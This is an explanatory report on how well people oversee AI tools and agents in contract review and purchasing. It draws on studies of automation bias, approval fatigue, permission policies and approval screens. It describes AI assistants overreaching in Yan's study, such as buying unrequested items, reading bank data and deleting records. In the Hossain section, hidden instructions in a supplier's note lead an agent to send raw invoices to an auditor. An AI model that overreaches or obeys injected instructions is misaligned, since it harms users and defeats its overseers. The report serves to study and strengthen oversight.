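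Students who used AI to combine the sources did 50% to 70% better at that stage than those who didn't, and finished sooner. All the students then wrote a legal analysis without AI. Those who had used it earlier still did better, so the tool seems to have helped them understand the material. This is encouraging for companies that worry their contract managers will lose the ability to read contracts, although an experiment on a single assignment can't show the effects of using AI for years.

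In the final stage, everyone used AI to revise their memos. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. The law school's account describes the decline as a sign that AI had replaced careful thinking, but gives no figures for this stage.

Part of the pattern could be due to chance. Students whose first drafts scored unusually high were probably a little lucky and would tend to score lower on a second attempt with or without AI, while unlucky students would tend to score higher. Everyone used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group that revised without it.

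Still, the danger is easy to picture in a contract. Suppose a senior lawyer has negotiated this wording for the bracket contract:

> **10.1 Liability cap.** Except for sums due under clause 9.1, the Supplier's total liability under this Agreement will not exceed the price the Buyer paid in the previous 12 months.

The lawyer asks an AI tool to make the contract shorter and plainer, and the tool drops the clause's first seven words. The clause reads better, but the manufacturer has lost its protection against an $8 million claim. The deletion is obvious in a comparison of the two versions, but the clause looks normal to a lawyer who reads only the new one.

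### Checking court files with quoted evidence

The Stanford study *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) is the most useful legal experiment on this question. Its team worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on lawsuits over unpaid debts. When the alleged debtor doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, which the court should grant only if the paperwork meets certain requirements. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case.

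An audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. Another 10% asked for too much money, and 32% needed corrections first. (A case could fall into more than one group.)

The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the model first copies the relevant quotes and tables from the case file, and software discards any that don't appear there. The model then recommends whether to find the requirement satisfied, with links to the pages it relied on, and the reviewer decides.

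After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Students who had it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The table totals the results for the seven requirements, using the paper's rounded figures. Each group reviewed 204 files, making 1,428 decisions.

| | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
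|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Wrong decisions | About 165 | About 104 | About 90 |
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | Not reported | 75 |
| Requirements wrongly rejected | About 143 | Not reported | About 76 |
| Time per decision | 49 seconds | Not reported | 37 seconds |

With the assistant, the students made about 75 fewer wrong decisions, but most of these were false alarms. They caught only eight more defects, which raised the detection rate from 75% to 84%. Six of the eight concerned one requirement, that the creditor not ask for more than it had asked for in the complaint. For the other requirements combined, the detection rate hardly changed. Checking a request against the complaint closely resembles comparing a contract with the term sheet, so the assistant might well help a contract reviewer who has both documents.

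Worledge and colleagues also found that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unaided student had judged correctly. The assistant made about 104 wrong recommendations and the students corrected more than half, so fewer than 52 of those errors remained. But the students made about 90 errors altogether, so in at least 38 or so cases a student overrode a correct recommendation. People who review AI output can add errors as well as remove them, and in this experiment the two nearly cancelled out, with the total falling only from about 104 to about 90.

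For a purchasing department, the comparison with the real court may matter more than the comparison between the two groups of students. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to block judgment. The court had granted all six. In the experiment, students without AI rejected eight of 11 files with such defects, and students with AI rejected nine. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes, whereas the court's staff had about four minutes and no standard checklist. The counts of defective files are very small, and the students without AI also wrongly rejected 18% of the files that had no such defect. Even so, the results suggest that time and a checklist may help reviewers catch defects more than an AI assistant does.

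The task was easier than reviewing a contract in one important way, because the law supplied the list of things to check. The students used the assistant for only one session, and Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on it too much over weeks or months. They plan a year-long study at the court.

### How automation bias works

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. A manager who reads a contract without help has to form an opinion of each clause. If the manager reads the AI's conclusion first, they only have to decide whether it looks wrong, and it seldom does when the explanation is fluent and confident.

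Checking also takes effort, which seems wasted when the tool is usually right. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a clause properly and the tool gets one clause in 100 wrong. The manager will spend an average of 500 minutes, more than a working day, to find each error. After a week of finding nothing, most people would check less carefully. This may even be sensible for the manager, who saves time while the company bears the loss from any missed error.

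People defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In contract review, this would mean people defer most where it could do the most harm. Anyone can check that Schedule 4 lists delivery addresses, but judging whether a liability cap is adequate takes legal knowledge and an idea of what could go wrong with the goods, so a reviewer has more reason to accept the AI's answer.

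Automation bias can also make people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes this as a separate type of error from following bad advice. Suppose a review tool flags three clauses in the bracket contract but misses a renewal clause it should have flagged. The lawyer studies those three carefully, skims the rest, and overlooks the renewal clause. Without the tool, the lawyer might have read the whole contract at the same speed and noticed the clause.

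Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

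So an expert who could do the job well alone got more than half of the cases wrong after seeing bad advice. The experiment is a warning for a company that plans to protect itself by assigning its best lawyer to the review. Its exact figures don't apply to contracts, though, because a radiologist is judging an image, while a lawyer can often settle a doubt by looking something up.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

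In the largest recent experiments on this subject, described in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles that were unrelated to law and had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

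Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ignore or overrule the chatbot.

In the first of the three experiments, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, the figure was 73.2%. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

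The figure of 80% needs some care, because many people would have got the puzzles wrong anyway:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

When the chatbot was wrong, participants made about 69 errors per 100 puzzles, whereas they would have made about 54 without it. The bad advice therefore caused around 14 more errors per 100, a serious effect but much smaller than readers might infer from the fact that 80% followed it.

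Surrendering to the chatbot did not lower people's overall scores. Participants who had the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right on average, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If the chatbot was right half the time, someone who always copied it would have got 50%. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of the research, deferring to AI can be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

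This is why good results from a team of people and AI are weak evidence that the people are catching errors. If a contract tool gets 98% of clauses right and the reviewer accepts everything, the team will also score 98%, which may well be better than a team of careful lawyers would do without AI. But the reviewer will have caught none of the tool's mistakes, and even one, such as a missing exception to a liability cap, could be serious.

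### What made people reject wrong answers

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether payment and feedback would make participants more careful. Some earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither payment nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of everything it said.

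That is a large improvement for a small reward, although people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it's unclear which of them caused the improvement. A company can easily offer reviewers a bonus for finding errors, but feedback is harder to arrange when a gap in an indemnity clause may stay hidden for years.

With 30 seconds per puzzle, participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit (72.3% and 74.6%), but those who resisted the wrong answer were much less likely to find the right one. In the pooled results, when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they overruled it and answered correctly only 6.2% of the time. In another 13.8% of these cases, they replaced its answer with a wrong one of their own. A rushed contract manager might similarly sense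 that a clause is odd but make it worse when revising it.

Experience of AI errors may also make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated how often they checked AI citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who never had. John and colleagues interpret checking as a reaction to these encounters, but frequent checking could instead lead to more encounters, since a student who checks more citations will find more fakes. The students also reported their own checking habits and probably overstated them.

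The same researchers asked three chatbots to decide 60 contract-law cases and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of the cases, and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, did so in 6.7%. A company therefore shouldn't tell its reviewers to concentrate on the clauses where the AI reports low confidence, at least until the company has tested whether those are the clauses the AI gets wrong.

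### From puzzles to contracts

There are reasons to expect that a lawyer would follow wrong AI answers less often than these participants did. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people find tempting, whereas a false claim that the steel index is in Schedule 4 has no intuitive appeal. Participants also chose when to consult the chatbot, and they probably did so more often when they were stuck, while a lawyer reviewing a contract hasn't given up on understanding it. And the participants had no client, licence or professional reputation to lose.

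Other differences make errors in contracts harder to catch. A puzzle is a few lines long, so participants knew where the difficulty was. An error in a contract could be anywhere in 40 pages, or it could be a missing clause. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, which gave participants many chances to become suspicious. A good contract tool makes far fewer mistakes, so its users have less reason to doubt it when it does make one. Finally, each puzzle has one provably correct answer, while a lawyer who suspects that a liability cap is too low may have no way to prove it and may be tempted to drop the point when the AI has already explained why the clause is acceptable.

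Lawyers would probably notice more than 20% of wrong cross-references and copying errors in a contract they actually read. The puzzles give no reason to expect the same for missing protections or for clauses that are harmful only in combination.

### Doctors who check AI-written messages

Contract law lacks an experiment on whether reviewers catch AI errors, but medicine has a similar one. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual mistakes or harmful omissions. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it.

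Doctors reviewing AI-generated messages missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use. They were qualified professionals checking short messages on a subject they deal with every day, so the result is more worrying for contract review than any result from the puzzle experiments.

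Human review has worked much better elsewhere in medicine. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. The software often produces words that make no sense in context, which alerts the reader, and it made so many errors that nobody could reasonably trust an unedited note. Reviewers of a modern language model's work have neither advantage, because its mistakes are rarer and read smoothly.

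*For the record* adds that omissions may be particularly hard for people to spot, and AI checkers struggle with them too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), researchers removed single facts from AI-written clinical notes and had AI models compare the notes with transcripts of the consultations. When a model scored a whole note, it did little better than chance at telling an incomplete note from the complete version. The best such design ranked the pair correctly up to 65% of the time. The researchers then had software list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one appeared in the note, which raised the figure to 79%. Even so, their best method caught only a little over a third of the incomplete notes at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

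For a contract, the equivalent would be to list every point in the negotiation log and look for each one in the draft. A person can work this way too, and the Stanford students' checklist had a similar structure. A reviewer who asks "Does clause 7.2 limit the annual increase to 5%?" knows what to look for, but one who only asks "Is anything missing?" has to imagine what that might be.

### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

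In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

Combining a person with the AI tended to beat either alone when the person was better at the task, but adding a person tended to lower the score when the AI was better. The combination helps only if people know when to overrule the AI, and someone who is worse at the task is usually also worse at spotting the cases where the AI is wrong. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among given options, and results were better when they created something, such as a text. Approving or rejecting a contract is a choice among given options, while negotiating a new clause is more like creating something.

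*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 doctors in which access to a language model barely improved their diagnoses. Doctors who could consult the model scored 76% on difficult cases, and doctors who couldn't scored 74%. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

The Stanford experiment is a partial exception. The students alone were less accurate than the assistant, but students working with the assistant were slightly more accurate than either alone on six of the seven requirements. The quotes may be the reason, because they let a student check a recommendation against the file in seconds instead of judging whether it sounded plausible. But the advantage over the assistant alone was only about one percentage point and was not statistically significant.

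The students spent about 14.5 hours reviewing the 204 files and finished with about 14 fewer errors than the assistant would have made alone, so each error avoided took about an hour of work. At the $400 an hour assumed earlier for contract review, each would cost about $400. That would be worth paying to avoid an error like the gap in the indemnity, which costs the manufacturer $60,000 a year on average, but not to avoid a misspelled address.

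This calculation treats all errors alike, and most of the errors in the experiment were false alarms about paperwork. To work out the cost of finding a serious error in its own contracts, a company needs to know how many serious errors its reviewers find. Until someone plants errors in AI-drafted contracts and counts how many reviewers catch, the best guesses range from the doctors' one third, when busy professionals approve fluent text, to the Stanford students' 84%, when reviewers have a checklist, quoted evidence and enough time. But the Stanford figure measures defects in the files, not mistakes made by the AI.

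## Whether people stop an agent's wrong actions

A lawyer who edits an AI-written contract has the whole text and can change any word of it. A manager who approves an agent's action often has only a short request and a choice between yes and no. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent sends this one:

> **Accept Amendment 3 to the bracket contract?** Supplier: approved. Price: $10.00, unchanged. Term: extended from one year to five.

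The approval request leaves out the wording of the amendment, the two previous amendments, what the agent told the supplier, and any offers it turned down. The manager can refuse the amendment but can't correct it. Approving also differs from editing because an approver has to predict the effects of something that hasn't happened yet, rather than look for mistakes in something that already exists.

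Software developers do both kinds of checking. A coding agent writes code, which the developer can read line by line, but it also asks permission for actions such as deleting files or changing a live system. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a company can't assume that a lawyer who reads contracts closely will read an agent's requests closely too. (The developers were describing their own habits, and a quick yes to a familiar, low-risk action isn't necessarily a mistake.)

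Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code were less likely to approve some of the riskiest actions, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest the comparison gives developers something concrete to check. A request to accept an amendment could include a marked-up contract for the same reason.

### Case-by-case approval and rules set in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

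One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first, or never do it.

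| | Approve every action | AI model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching requests that people accepted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In the comparison that Yan preregistered before collecting the data, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rules and the AI reviewer was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results supported neither of Yan's other predictions, that rules would take less time than approving every action and that they would match people's stated preferences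 better than the AI reviewer did.

Nineteen of the 35 people with rules joined late, when Yan was recruiting only for that group. Without them the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the late recruitment doesn't explain it.

The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask first", which left them to decide during the day, and they then usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered.

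The clearest case is private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing the user needed, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Twenty-three chose "ask first" and then approved 70% of the requests. Before the simulation, participants had also said which actions they would never allow, but when the assistant later asked for permission to take those actions, they approved 24 of 56. A purchasing manager who has resolved never to accept exclusivity might similarly approve it when the request comes with a price of $9.60.

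The 40% acceptance rate under case-by-case approval includes some actions that people may have had good reason to accept, because Yan counted any action beyond what the user had asked as overreach, whether or not it did harm. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems sensible. Without that action, the rate falls to 32%. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance, just as a manager may have good reason to accept a term outside the agent's mandate. It is harder to defend the third of participants who let the assistant permanently delete an old work record that nobody had mentioned.

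The experiment doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute between approval and limits. Prior approval did better than rules, but it still let through two overreaching actions in five. Most of the rules escalated decisions to a person, so the result is weak evidence against firm limits. It does cast doubt on the advice to write a mandate that sends every unfamiliar term to a manager, since that protects the company only if the manager is willing to refuse. If a company already knows it doesn't want a term, it should forbid the term outright and make exceptions inconvenient, for instance by requiring a second person to agree.

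The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user needed. Such rules work only if the software correctly identifies what they cover. Yan built a system that uses a language model to sort an agent's possible actions into categories so that software can apply the user's rules. In a test on 120 tools, it failed to stop 14% of those that a "never" rule should have blocked. A ban on exclusivity might fail the same way if the supplier writes that the buyer "will purchase all of its requirements" without using the word "exclusivity".

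People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group that blocked the fewest actions. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers were also more confident when they had a chatbot that was often wrong. So a company learns little by asking its managers whether they feel in control of their agents.

### Requests that show their consequences

A person can refuse a harmful action only if the request makes the harm visible. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from purchasing. A user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks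 ordinary, so nothing in the request seems wrong.

In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
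| Also the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last screen displayed a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The statement was linked to the recorded steps, and the reviewer had to compare it with the instruction.

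Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The last two screens contained the same information, and after adjustment the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the consequence screen than with the plain log (95% credible interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The consequence screen may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided faster with it. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and each screen had only 20 users.

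The fuller screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters a lot when unsafe requests are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would lead them to stop about three more unsafe requests and refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. Reviewing the 1,000 requests would also take nearly five hours longer. The change would be well worth making if an unsafe request could cost the company $6 million, but not for routine orders of office supplies.

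The same approach could help with contract amendments. Suppose the bracket contract lasts one year and lets the manufacturer leave on 60 days' notice, and the agent has already accepted two changes:

> **Amendment 1.** If the Buyer ends this Agreement early, it will pay for any part of the Minimum Volume that it has not yet bought.
>
> **Amendment 2.** The Minimum Volume is 150,000 of the Goods for each year of the term.

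Neither seems dangerous. The manufacturer plans to buy 200,000 brackets anyway, and leaving early would cost it at most $1.5 million. Amendment 3 then extends the term to five years. A manager who remembers the right to leave on 60 days' notice may see no harm in that. But if the manufacturer left before buying any brackets under the longer term, it would owe

5 years × 150,000 brackets × $10 = $7.5 million

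A better request would show the manager's original instruction, such as a ban on commitments above $2 million. Below that, it would show that the three amendments together raise the maximum cost of leaving from $1.5 million to $7.5 million, with a link to each amendment.

The consequence screen might not be enough when a violation depends on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the screen, the same number as with the log. Hossain and colleagues think a single sentence may compress such a chain too much. For the amendments, showing the multiplication as well as the total would probably help.

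The researchers also tested software that used the same records to block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with hidden malicious instructions, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 52 runs without the block and in 6 with it. The number of legitimate tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. The tests used small, older models and scripted attacks, but the result supports automatic blocks wherever a company can state its rule precisely. But the software depends on complete records. When some were missing, it blocked so many actions that the agent finished only 77% of its legitimate tasks. An amendment that someone agreed by phone and never entered in the system would leave a similar gap.

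### More requests than anyone can read

Better screens take longer to read, and reviewers may not have the time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company was also processing more contracts. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

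*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that this figure is an estimate based on the average amount of text per session. Nobody needs to read all of that text, since much of an agent's output is intermediate work. But the estimate covers only reading, and deciding whether a liability cap is adequate takes much longer than reading it. Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, which saves time but means they again depend on a selection of what happened.

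A purchasing department could reach this point quickly. If a company runs 2,000 negotiations a year and its agents send managers five requests in each, the managers receive 10,000 requests a year, or about 40 every working day. Reviewing them would take more than three hours a day at five minutes each but only 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, and most companies would be tempted to choose the shorter review.

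Part of the pressure to hurry may be unnecessary. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, 80% of the delays in Anthropic's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein observes that the company's study does not cover whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. In contracting it often doesn't, because a supplier will rarely walk away over a one-day wait for an answer about a five-year term.

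Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who checks each request called the checking exhausting, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

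Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. A reviewer who approves requests that often will find it easy to approve the next one without thinking. The high rate doesn't prove that the users are careless, though, because a good agent mostly asks to do sensible things.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. The result gives little reason to expect that a training course on AI risks will make people review actions more closely, though knowing about incidents probably doesn't cause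 carelessness.

To avoid the time a rewrite would take, half of the developers sometimes accepted code without fully understanding it, and 46% feared that others would blame them for such code. A contract manager is in a similar position when an agent has drafted a 40-page agreement with an unfamiliar indemnity and the supplier expects a signature by Friday. The manager would have to start again after refusing the draft, but would face no immediate consequences for approving it.

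Approval can fail even when the reviewer understands the request, if the agent then does something else. One practitioner in the interviews approved an action expecting one result and got another. A signing system can prevent this by tying each approval to the exact text of the contract, so any later change cancels the approval.

### Three approvals at Citibank

People approved things they hadn't understood long before AI agents began requesting approval. In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent roughly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

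Citibank's software could not easily pay the interest alone. Staff had to enter a repayment of the whole loan and direct the principal to an account inside the bank, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains in *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*. Otherwise the software would send the principal out of the bank, which the law firm Cadwalader's memo *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* describes as the default for any payment.

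Citibank required three people to handle each such payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes a "maker" who entered the payment, a "checker" who verified it and an "approver" who did a final review. None of them caught the error. According to the trial court's ruling, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), keeping the principal inside the bank required changing three fields on the screen. The maker changed only one, and all three believed that was enough.

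The checker and the approver misunderstood the software in the same way as the maker, so their reviews did not protect against that error. A second AI model may likewise miss the same gaps as the first. Two managers who both believe the bracket contract can end on 60 days' notice would approve Amendment 3 just as readily.

The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount. It looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. A screen showing the $900 million about to leave next to the $7.8 million due would have been much harder to misread. A software limit that blocked any payment far above the interest owed would also have worked.

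Citibank discovered the error the next day. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The trial court let them keep it. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, two years after the payment. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that the chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate. More automation is a reasonable response, but the mistake happened partly because the software sent money out by default.

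### How closely these tasks resemble signing a contract

The Citibank payment is the only case here in which professionals approved a large financial commitment, and a single case can't show how often such approvals fail. The experiments measure how often oversight fails, but their participants supervised software agents or simulated errands.

They are most relevant to the frequent small decisions around a contract, such as accepting an amendment, releasing an order or answering an agent that has reached its price limit. A manager making these decisions also gets a short request, has little time and can only say yes or no. Some of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios came from procurement.

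Yan's experiment is less relevant to a major contract that a manager has expected for weeks and reads with a lawyer. In the experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, with no real money at stake. Someone who spends three hours on a $2 million agreement and has to answer for it would presumably refuse more wrong actions.

In other respects, contracts are harder to oversee than code. Developers can often reverse a bad change or confine an agent to a copy of the system where it can do little damage, so some of their casual approvals are reasonable. Of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to grant permission in such a controlled environment. A manager who signs a contract just as casually can't restore yesterday's version. Mistakes in a contract also take longer to appear than mistakes in code, which tend to show up as soon as someone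 runs it.

As in the puzzle experiments, participants saw a far higher share of bad cases than a company normally would. Seven of Yan's 18 actions overreached, and half of the requests in the four-screen experiment were unsafe. A manager who has approved 200 sound amendments in a row has much less reason to be suspicious of Amendment 3.

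## Which decisions need a person

A company can often decide whether to review an agreement by comparing the cost of the review with the loss it prevents. It needs four estimates: the chance of a serious error (*p*), the loss if the error gets through (*L*), the detection rate (*d*) and the cost of the review (*c*). Review pays when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

and it leaves an expected loss of

*p* × *L* × (1 − *d*)

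The standard version of this rule is to review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss the fault would cause. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces this version to the 1970s. It leaves out *d*, and so assumes that reviewers find every fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar rule for financial documents that also counts the errors left after review.

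### Two invented contracts

The inputs in this table are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them. The 40% detection rate is slightly higher than the one third that doctors achieved with AI-written messages.

| | Routine renewal | Bespoke supply agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error (*p*) | 2% | 10% |
| Loss if it gets through (*L*) | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 40% | 40% |
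| Cost of review (*c*) | $60 | $5,000 |
| Loss that review prevents, on average | $40 | $80,000 |
| Loss that remains, on average | $60 | $120,000 |
| Detection rate at which review breaks even | 60% | 2.5% |

Reviewing the renewal costs $60 and saves $40, so the company should skip it. Reviewing the supply agreement saves 16 times what it costs, and would be worth paying for even if the reviewer caught only one error in 40.

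The company should have someone review the supply agreement, but it shouldn't treat the agreement as safe afterwards, because $120,000 of expected loss remains. A second reviewer who caught 40% of the remaining errors would save another $48,000. That assumes the second reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first, whereas Citibank's three approvers all missed the same one. Negotiating terms that halve the possible loss would instead save $60,000, and doesn't depend on a reviewer catching errors.

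Reviewers also block good terms. If *f* is the chance that a reviewer blocks a sound agreement and *B* is the cost of doing so, then

net value of review = *p* × *L* × *d* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose the reviewer blocks one in five sound supply agreements, each worth $500,000. The false alarms cost 0.9 × 0.2 × $500,000 = $90,000 on average, which is more than the $75,000 review otherwise gains. Usually a false alarm causes only a few days' delay and an awkward call to the supplier, so *B* is much smaller. But a company whose lawyers regularly block good deals could lose money by sending them more contracts.

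### Where the formula misleads

The formula multiplies averages, which can hide the worst errors. Suppose the 10% chance of an error in the supply agreement consists of an 8% chance of a wrong reference, which costs $250,000, and a 2% chance of a missing protection, which costs $9 million. The average loss is still $2 million. If reviewers find half of the wrong references and none of the missing protections, the detection rate is still 40%. But review now saves only

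8% × $250,000 × 50% = $10,000

and leaves $190,000. Since people find omissions harder to spot, a company should do the calculation separately for each kind of error.

The detection rate also depends on how many contracts the company sends for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so adding the renewals to a lawyer's pile could lower the detection rate on the supply agreement. Review also costs more than the reviewer's hourly rate because other work has to wait, as *Queue & AI* (2026) points out. When reviewers are short of time, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) would have them take the cases with the largest expected saving first.

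Better AI can lower the detection rate too. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts only as long as checking is worth the time. When the AI makes fewer errors, the worker spends less time looking for them. The work gets faster, but the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same until the AI is good enough that the worker stops checking.

Overconfidence makes this worse. Lijo told an AI reviewer that a drafting system made errors one-tenth as often as it did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may react less sharply, but a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy could plausibly have a similar effect on a purchasing manager.

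Nobody knows *p* or *L* for an unusual deal, but the company doesn't need exact values. With the other figures unchanged, reviewing the supply agreement is worth the cost if the chance of a serious error is above about 0.6%, and few people would expect a new 40-page contract to be safer than that. The renewal is harder to decide, because review would be worth the cost if the error rate were 3% instead of 2%.

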